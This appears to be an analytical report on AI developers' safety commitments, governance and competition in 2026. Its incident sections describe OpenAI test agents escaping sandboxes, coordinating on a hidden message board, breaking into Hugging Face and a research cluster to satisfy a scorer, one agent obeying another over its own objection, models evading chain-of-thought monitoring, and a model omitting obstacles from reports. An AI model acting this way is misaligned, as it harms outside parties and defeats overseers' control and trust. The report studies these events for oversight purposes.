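- Anthropic is ahead: it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then wait until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Its rivals are careful: it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a convincing case for safety. Anthropic must then wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

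Neither situation seems to exist in December 2026. OpenAI is level with Anthropic on Epoch's index, and a single careless competitor would rule out the second situation. So if Anthropic's next model crossed the threshold tomorrow, the policy probably wouldn't require the company to wait. Anthropic could still choose to wait, but outsiders can't enforce a delay that a company hasn't promised. Version 3.1 made the freedom to wait explicit, and Anthropic has since postponed a pretraining run to January.

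Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable. He prefers this to Anthropic quietly breaking the old promise just before a release. A harsher objection is that if the pledge had always depended on what rivals did, Anthropic could have written that condition into it in 2023. Staff, customers and legislators who trusted the unconditional version had no warning that it would lapse under severe competition, when they would need it most.

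The collective argument has some force, but it doesn't show that pausing alone is pointless. In Gan's model, one company's restraint still lowered the danger. Anthropic would answer that a company that paused and fell behind would lose its influence over the others.

The old pledge was never fully credible because Anthropic could rewrite it, and eventually did. But it set a fairly clear standard, so employees and journalists could have said when the company broke it. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish much more about its risks, though it is less clear what would count as a violation.

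### OpenAI releases a Critical model

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before. OpenAI had set the Critical threshold in advance and now had to decide what to do with the model.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards good enough for that level, which it had not yet done when it adopted the framework.

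Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra on 7 August, and that on 18 August the work was still on hold pending systems that met a stricter security standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI also said on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

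On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra, first to selected organisations. The version for the general public refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI limited the full capabilities to a small group.

This decision is defensible. Crossing a threshold is supposed to trigger safeguards, and a restricted release gives defenders a tool they need. Keeping a model inside the company does not guarantee safety, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. OpenAI also gave up several weeks of work on its most valuable new model and told the public about the problem within a day.

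A safety framework is meant to settle the hard decision before there is a finished product to sell. OpenAI was still working out what Critical safeguards should be while Astra was on hold, and then decided that it had them without needing any outside body to agree. The decision would have been much more credible if OpenAI had published the standard a year earlier and let someone else certify that Astra met it.

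OpenAI has since become more specific. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that on 18 November the company published separate safeguards for research, internal use and outside use. It trains models without an internet connection and stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has got online. For research jobs, a system stops the model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An inspector could test that time limit, but only if OpenAI allowed it.

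OpenAI's proposal for industry-wide limits on superintelligence is much vaguer about enforcement. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI hasn't specified who would enforce the limits, and outsiders can't verify the perplexity figures it has published as a possible measure.

### Who can overrule the chief executive

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors had unusually strong legal power over Sam Altman, because they had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. They dismissed him, saying he had lost their confidence. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes how Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capitalists, and employees with valuable equity then pressured the directors. Altman returned after five days, and two of the directors who had voted against him resigned.

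The board almost certainly had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, but it could not run OpenAI without its staff, most of whom were threatening to leave for Microsoft. The episode is an imperfect test of safety oversight because the directors never publicly tied the dismissal to a particular danger. If they had been able to show the staff a clear warning, more employees might have supported them.

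Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has controlled a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The Foundation appoints and can remove those directors, and its safety committee can stop a release. OpenAI also made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. These are stronger than a company policy because OpenAI needs someone else's consent to change them. OpenAI could still ask for changes, and a legal scholar told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if it did so because the structure was getting in the way of a stock market listing. The Foundation's independence was also limited at the start, since nearly the same people sat on both boards.

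Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, with a more elaborate division of power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October for its own listing, sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other directors |
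| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few limited matters |
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share, within the remaining 49.9% |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it |

The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The lawyers who designed it wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that its power to elect directors would grow in stages. A forum comment by Ewan Kingston quotes Anthropic's announcement that directors appointed by the trust became a majority in April 2026. The company had dropped its promise to pause seven weeks earlier, so the board approved that change before the trust's appointees held a majority.

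If the trustees came to believe that a new model was too dangerous, they couldn't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to persuade the directors they had elected to halt the model or appoint a new chief executive, or replace those directors with others who would. They would also need to find out about the danger in time. Anthropic must brief them regularly, but it usually sends them a Risk Report only after management has approved it. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose current members are the chief executive of Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

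The trust's power may not be secure. An older essay, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, and Fortune still reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. After the listing, the main threat may come from the founders and employees, who could together overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

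A majority of the founders decides how their 50.1% vote is cast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four founders could therefore control that vote while all seven remain. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* says the arrangement lasts until about three years after fewer than three founders are left. It also says it is unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders were no longer devoted to safety.

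This structure should protect Anthropic's safety decisions from impatient shareholders. It offers less protection from the founders, who could sincerely convince themselves that a risky model was worth releasing. During OpenAI's crisis, Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing couldn't happen at his company. His answer comforted them, but it might disappoint someone who wants a board that can remove a reckless chief executive.

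### Grades and laws

The Future of Life Institute tries to embarrass AI companies with weak safety practices by publishing grades. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek each got a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential disaster.

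The Index makes policies easier to compare, but it depends mostly on what companies write down or choose to tell the graders. The institute also campaigns against the race to superintelligence, so a company with a poor grade can dismiss the grade as partisan. These grades came before Anthropic's version 3.0 and the release of Astra. A bad grade hurts a company only if customers or recruits care about it.

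Laws can impose one, and a company can't rewrite them alone:

| Law | In force | Main duties for the largest developers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; explain material changes within 30 days; report critical incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
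| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law lets the state attorney general enforce a company's own framework, but that framework may not include the promises the public knows best. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles California's requirements in a separate compliance document. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how it meets the Californian and European rules, and says some practices in its Preparedness Framework go beyond the law. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

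The fines are small too. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. If delaying a model by a week lost the company even 1% of that week's revenue, the delay would cost nearly $13 million. A single California fine could not make delaying cheaper than releasing the model, though the resulting lawsuits and bad publicity might.

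The European law allows larger fines. A fine of three per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. The European Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. A company that refuses to sign the EU's code of practice, as Meta did, still faces these fines and powers, because the code is only one way to show that it complies with the Act.

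## When a competitor catches up

Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model when the company has a significant lead, so the value of that promise depends on how long leads last, and they have become short. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest stay at the top, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of first place since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

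The model that overtakes the leader can also come from the same company, as when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro outscored its GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026. A company's lead therefore often lasts longer than a single model's.

### How far behind the followers are

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier range from about two months, for Kimi K3.1 Pro at its release, to ten months. The estimates differ partly because the tests measure different skills. In one test in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, for example, models reason about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

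| Who trails whom | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Open models behind closed | 3 months, about 7 points | Capabilities Index, older estimate by Epoch AI |
| Open models behind closed | 4 months, 8 points | Capabilities Index since January 2026, Epoch AI |
| Open models behind closed | 6–7 months | Cybersecurity, October 2026, Epoch AI |
| Open models behind closed | About 7 months | Furniture assembly, September 2026, Epoch AI |
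| Chinese models behind American | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Capabilities Index since 2023, Epoch AI |

Whether the test questions are secret matters even more than the skill being tested. *How far behind are open models* (2026) covers 17 benchmarks. For each one, it counts the months between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same, with scores usually set five percentage points apart. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 passed several of the same marks 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025.

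Open models trail closed ones by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. The researchers who reported these gaps suspect that developers of open models leave test questions in their training data or tune their models to the tests. The gap on private benchmarks could also be somewhat overstated, because evaluators who want to protect their questions often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup there can lower the score. Still, the researchers speculate that the gap on real work is larger than on any benchmark. A business choosing a model should probably pay more attention to the private tests.

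The method of counting matters too. Epoch AI finds that its frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the 8-point gap between open and closed models takes almost seven months to cover:

8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9 months

Epoch measured a lag of only four months, but a lag counted back to when a closed model first had the same score looks short if the leaders have just made a big jump. For example, in June GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*).

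Release dates also leave out models that a company keeps to itself. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Anyone counting public releases would have missed most of that lead while it existed. Followers may have unreleased models too, so release dates can either understate or overstate a lead.

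The biggest disagreement is about China. By Epoch's measure, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has almost completely closed. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that, according to Stanford, the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025 and Anthropic's top model was 2.7% ahead in March 2026. A percentage like this is hard to convert into a lead in months, because a few points near the top of a benchmark can take much longer to gain than the same number lower down.

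Keeping test questions private doesn't end the dispute, because readers still have to trust whoever runs the test. In *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, an online discussion of a US government evaluation of DeepSeek, one participant thought the company had tuned its model to public tests, but admitted that a less charitable reader would notice that American models did best on tests only the US government could run. Seven months is a reasonable middle estimate of how far Chinese models lag in general ability, and it falls within Amodei's range of six to 12 months.

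### What protects a company longest

A lead in capability disappears fastest, and a lead in cost lasts a little longer. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei guessed that better methods were cutting the cost of training a model of a given ability about fourfold a year. If so, a company that trains at half its rivals' cost loses the advantage in six months unless it keeps improving. Google's own chips should give it a more durable saving, since a rival can't copy a chip programme that quickly.

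Customers who use a model through an API can switch to a competitor's with fairly little work. In 2025 Anthropic earned most of its revenue from its API, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, so its income was unusually dependent on having a very good model.

Distribution, meaning an existing route to many users, lasts longest. Albergotti's *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3* (2025) reported that Google's Gemini app had 650 million monthly users in November 2025. By August 2026 it had more than a billion, according to Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks* (2026), even though rivals had overtaken Google's best model several times in between. Google can put a model in front of people who already use its search engine, phones and email. They may not like it, but this reach gives Google time to build a better one. Anthropic has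 no comparable audience, so it has more reason to hurry when it falls behind.

Four episodes give some idea of how companies respond. The useful questions about each are what the rival did, what the company changed, whether safety work suffered, and whether the change lasted.

### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google already had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but had kept it from the general public, partly because it worried about false and offensive answers. The New York Times reported that December that Google's management had declared a "code red" within three weeks of the launch.

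The newspaper reported in January 2023 that Google planned to unveil more than 20 AI products that year, "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take, and create a "green lane" to speed up reviews of whether products were fair and ethical. Google announced its Bard chatbot on 6 February, and a factual error in the first demonstration helped wipe about $100 billion off its parent company's value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public in March and merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April.

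There is unusually direct evidence that safety review suffered. The New York Times reported in April 2023 that two Google reviewers had tried to stop Bard's launch, and that the head of the company's responsible-innovation group had altered their risk assessment. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks. Bloomberg reported the same month that employees had called Bard a "pathological liar" in internal discussions. These accounts come from staff who disagreed with the launch, but Google's management proposed the faster reviews.

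The change has lasted. The merged laboratory still builds Gemini, and Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* counts four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks this autumn. But Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on Epoch's index only at the end of March 2025, 28 months after ChatGPT's launch, and search advertising funded Google's work until then.

### American developers after DeepSeek R1

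DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, but R1 never led Epoch's index. OpenAI's o1 held first place until Google's model arrived in March. Investors were reacting to R1's low cost and to the fact that a Chinese company short of advanced chips had built it.

Amodei argued in his January essay that the reaction to DeepSeek's R1 was excessive. He thought the real innovation was V3, the pretrained model R1 was built on, which had come out about a month before R1. DeepSeek said V3 cost $6 million to train, and commentators compared this with the billions that American companies spend. Amodei replied that they were comparing the cost of one training run with a company's entire budget. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3 was roughly as good as American models seven to ten months older.

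He argued that if the cost of a given ability falls fourfold a year, a model as good as last year's should cost a quarter as much. He estimated that V3 was also less capable than the previous year's American models, by an amount equivalent to about a factor of two in training cost. Together these make a factor of eight, so V3 would be on trend if it cost an eighth as much as those models. DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to reach that point on the curve before the Americans did.

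Amodei said R1 was cheap to make because reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that even $1 million bought large gains. He expected the number of companies that could build good reasoning models to shrink quickly as this training became more expensive, but that hasn't happened. By mid-2026 Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba all had models scoring above GPT-5 on Epoch's index. He was more accurate about the gap, which *How far behind are open models* finds was smallest around R1's release and has grown since. Amodei was defending both a competing product and the chip export controls he supports, which is a reason for some caution about his figures.

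Sam Altman replied more briefly, calling R1 impressive and writing on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases." OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, 11 days after R1, but it had announced the o3 family in December, so R1 can explain at most the exact date. The more visible change was OpenAI's return to open weights that August. No good evidence connects R1 directly to a cut in safety work, though within three months OpenAI faced complaints about rushed testing. Amodei has kept the position he took in response to R1. His November 2026 essay links AI regulation at home to tight controls on chips for China, according to InfoQ, a Chinese technology publication.

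### OpenAI after Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. It scored 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, compared with 17.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, according to ITPro's *Google launches flagship Gemini 3 model and Google Antigravity*. On MathArena Apex, a set of hard mathematical problems, it scored 23.4% to GPT-5.1's 1%. Its lead on Epoch's index was smaller, at 3.6 points, or about three months of progress at the usual rate.

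This time OpenAI declared the code red. In early December, The Wall Street Journal and other outlets reported on an internal memo in which Altman told staff to concentrate on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. He postponed work on advertising, on shopping and health agents, and on Pulse, a personal daily briefing. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 28 days after GPT-5.1, which had come 98 days after GPT-5.

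GPT-5.2 scored 153.75 on Epoch's index against 153.43 for Gemini 3 Pro, a difference far inside the margin of error. OpenAI closed the gap in 23 days. It can't have built a new model from scratch in that time, so it must already have had most of GPT-5.2 ready. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, told reporters that the code red had helped but wasn't the reason for the release date.

None of the projects listed as postponed was safety work. But The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees wanted a later release so they could improve the model, and that executives went ahead anyway. This is evidence of hurry, but it doesn't show whether anyone skipped a safety test. The code red was brief. Altman said on the day of the launch that he expected to end it by January, and by February advertising was part of OpenAI's plans again.

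### Anthropic and OpenAI after Gemini 4 Neon

Google launched Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, so any account of its effects is provisional. Neon is cheaper and faster than Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, yet it came third on the Artificial Analysis index with 61 points. Claude Fable 5.2 still led with 65. Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol 57, and that Opus 5.5 beat Neon on two coding tests.

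Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* points out that Neon leads the separate Artificial Analysis ranking of coding agents. Much of Anthropic's business is in coding, so this result is more threatening than third place overall.

Neon costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, well under half of Fable 5.2's price. Google says that at the default setting a task costs 32% less on Neon than on Carbon. Free Press Journal reports that Artificial Analysis found a saving of about 17%, and that Carbon's current promotional price per token is lower than Neon's. The saving therefore depends on Neon using fewer tokens to finish a task.

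There is little early usage data. Neon ranks second on Agent Arena, which compares models on more than 4,200 real working sessions, but the ranking doesn't show how many customers have switched. The Gemini app's figure of a billion users dates from August, before Neon existed. Google reports that the model strayed from its assigned task in 0.09% of safety tests, but nobody outside the company has verified this.

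Neither rival has visibly sped up in reply. Anthropic completed the largest stock market listing on record the day after Neon's launch, so investors weren't pulling out. On 30 November Anthropic announced a delay to a training run, and OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry. Some commenters quoted by InfoQ accused both companies of wanting a slowdown because they feared competing with Google. The dates don't fit that theory well for Anthropic, whose prospectus had already disclosed a delay on 26 October, as Tech Trenches notes. A better test will come in spring 2027, when customers have had time to renew or cancel their contracts.

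### Has testing become shorter?

The best-documented comparison is between two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and o3. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months making it safer before launching it in March 2023. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, METR said it had tested the model for about three weeks, which it described as a relatively short time. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI's six months included further training and METR was only one of the testers.

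Journalists have reported shorter periods from inside OpenAI:

- GPT-4o, May 2024: The Washington Post reported that OpenAI squeezed its tests for catastrophic risk into a single week, and that staff had planned the launch party before knowing the results. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It announced the model one day before Google's annual developer conference.
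- o3, April 2025: the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the tests, reported that some testers had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities had come to light only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

These reports are credible because several people described the same pattern and the company didn't deny the short schedules, but they rest mostly on unnamed staff. Neither proves that a rival caused the hurry, though the timing of GPT-4o makes competition with Google a likely cause. Google also had a documented lapse in this period, when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the safety documentation weeks later. The delay kept outsiders uninformed, but it doesn't show that Google tested the model for less time.

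Estimates for the whole industry are much weaker. Developers don't publish comparable start and end dates for their tests, so any claim that testing has shrunk by a particular percentage lacks solid evidence. Calendar time is also a crude measure, because an automated system can run thousands of tests in a night but may miss a danger that a skilled person would find after weeks of trying.

But developers have also delayed models for safety reasons. Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025 but held back Deep Think, its strongest version, for more safety tests. According to InfoQ, OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra this autumn because the model needed more time to meet its safety requirements. Competition clearly can shorten testing, and it probably did at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, but the evidence doesn't support a steady decline in testing across all developers up to the present.

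### Whether AI researchers widen the lead

If AI speeds up AI research, the company with the best model might pull away from everyone else. Amodei raised this possibility in his DeepSeek essay, writing that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage. METR's researchers believe AI itself accounts for much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, according to the Associated Press.

Whether AI systems that do research lengthen a leader's lead depends on when its rivals get them too. Suppose two developers each improve by 14 points a year, and one is three months, or 3.5 points, ahead. Suppose also that these systems then double the pace of any developer that has them.

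| Who gets AI researchers | Gap afterwards | Time the follower needs to match the leader's current model |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 3.5 points | About 6 weeks |
| The follower three months later, when it reaches the leader's old level | 7 points | 3 months |
| Only the leader, for a year | 17.5 points | 15 months |

In the middle case, the lead stays at three months but covers twice as much capability. This could still matter a great deal for safety, because for those three months the leader would have a model that its rival could neither match nor defend against.

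Several things make the first case more likely. A developer that sells its best model also sells it to its rivals' engineers, unless it refuses to serve them. Staff change jobs and take ideas with them, and companies distill each other's models. Research also needs compute for experiments, so a company with brilliant AI researchers and too few chips would still have to wait for results.

Recent scores fit the first case best, at least among the leaders. The record on Epoch's index rose from about 161 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 to 174 with Fable 5.2 in November. This is about 23 points a year, well above the long-run rate of 14, although Epoch revises its scores between editions. Progress seems to have accelerated, yet OpenAI matched Fable 5.2 within weeks. The trend for followers is less clear. Open models have on average fallen further behind since early 2025, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was only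 about two months behind at release.

Secrecy could make a lead last longer. InfoQ reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects that AI could help produce a cluster of basic advances in pretraining as early as 2027. A company that discovered a much better training method and kept it private would be in the third case until somebody else found it. Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. That would make theft harder and a future lead more likely to last longer than seven weeks.

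## When systems cause harm or escape their limits

Restricted computing clusters are meant to keep thieves out. In 2026 frontier developers also had trouble keeping their own models in. An accident of this kind can change a developer's strategy by four routes:

- The company's own alarm: managers or staff become worried enough to stop something themselves. This can happen within hours, but only if somebody notices the problem, and the same managers usually decide when to start again.
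- Lost customers: buyers move to a competitor they trust more. This works best when the accident hurts the people who pay.
- Legal liability: victims sue, or prosecutors bring charges. Cases take years, and a small accident leads to small damages even if it could easily have been a large one.
- Government action: officials investigate, fine the company or order it to stop. They can bind every competitor at once, but they usually depend on the company for the facts.

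### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers, and said it didn't know whose it was. The system had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

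The models were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around this isolation and turned a shared internal service into a message board, where they traded discoveries and divided up work. Some of them then broke into Hugging Face and took a limited amount of private data. Others gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, and that activity finally set off an alert on 19 July. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

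OpenAI investigated with help from the security company CrowdStrike, and Hugging Face published a technical account. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated separately. Three of their researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board. Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task, and that they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it.

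In July, Fortune (2026) described the agents behind the break-in as looking for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI later said that most of them already had the answers. According to OpenAI, some had read online that the scorer also checked how an agent got its answer, so they kept breaking into systems to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so attacking another company did not improve the agents' scores.

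No person told the agents to do this, but OpenAI's training had probably encouraged it. The company found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had then reinforced it. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents declined to join in. One objected that it had no permission to attack Hugging Face, but went ahead after another agent posted a "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

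### Seven weeks of missed warnings

OpenAI had plenty of warning, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, and another reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team saw both behaviours before the end of May. When the agents' activity crashed the shared service on 4 July, the people who fixed it didn't know what that team had seen. The repair incidentally wiped the agents' message board, and testing resumed. The agents had rebuilt the board by 8 July.

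OpenAI already used automated monitors in many of its training runs to read the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it acts, but it had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test.

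These are OpenAI's own estimates, and it tuned the monitors with hindsight. Still, they suggest that much of the failure could be fixed without a long slowdown. A company could learn a lot from an accident like this and resume training at full speed within weeks.

In July, METR had argued that AI companies should log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones, according to The Decoder. OpenAI has voluntarily allowed one such outside investigation. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. That makes their report much better evidence than a company's word alone. But six days is a short time to study a multi-day attack by a thousand agents, and investigators who need a company's permission can't demand documents the company wants to withhold.

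### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

OpenAI first locked away the research model's weights and delayed its main reinforcement learning runs. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also moving resources towards safety. OpenAI did this partly because of the accident and partly because it was still preparing safeguards for Astra.

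The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. On 26 August OpenAI said it was using smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead. It started the large run two days later. It may already have had most of the evidence, but outsiders could not see what had satisfied it.

On 20 September another research model escaped, this time using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained it and paused more work than it had in August, including testing and internal use of its most capable models with access to tools. It then had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it repaired the flaws and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI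 model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. That was three weeks after training had resumed, a long delay for a company that wants others to follow its example, because a rival deciding whether to slow down as well would need to know that OpenAI had already started again. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood had published further weaknesses from a pilot review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

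### The model OpenAI shelved

During the September pause, OpenAI also canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites similar reporting by The New York Times. OpenAI's own description was milder. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

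This is OpenAI's most convincing act of restraint in 2026, because it had a newer model nearly ready to sell, its competitors were releasing theirs, and no law required it to wait. The delay was fairly short, though. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have appeared.

It is less clear whether the replacement, GPT-6.2, fixed the problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, which says that GPT-6.2 did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which seems similar to one of the faults that sank GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, so thezvi thinks equal scores probably mean that OpenAI is losing ground.

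GPT-6.1 may have been much worse than both GPT-6 and GPT-6.2. Without GPT-6.1's scores for comparison, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed or whether OpenAI relaxed the standard. A more serious worry for the future is that GPT-6.2 was better than GPT-6 at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. That monitoring is central to OpenAI's plan for preventing another break-in.

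### Why customers and courts mattered less

OpenAI acted almost entirely out of its own alarm. The break-in did not affect customers' data or interrupt its products, so customers had little reason to leave. Investors weren't pulling out either, since OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg. This fits Trout's expectation that markets discipline a company weakly when its accidents hurt somebody else.

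Liability had little visible effect. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That makes a criminal case harder, since hacking laws generally depend on intent. A negligence claim wouldn't require intent, but even a $1 billion judgment would be less than 0.1% of OpenAI's valuation. Liability could become a much larger threat if more victims come forward. By late October OpenAI had told over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

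The government acted only after the first repairs. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the break-in in September, after OpenAI had restarted its largest run.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

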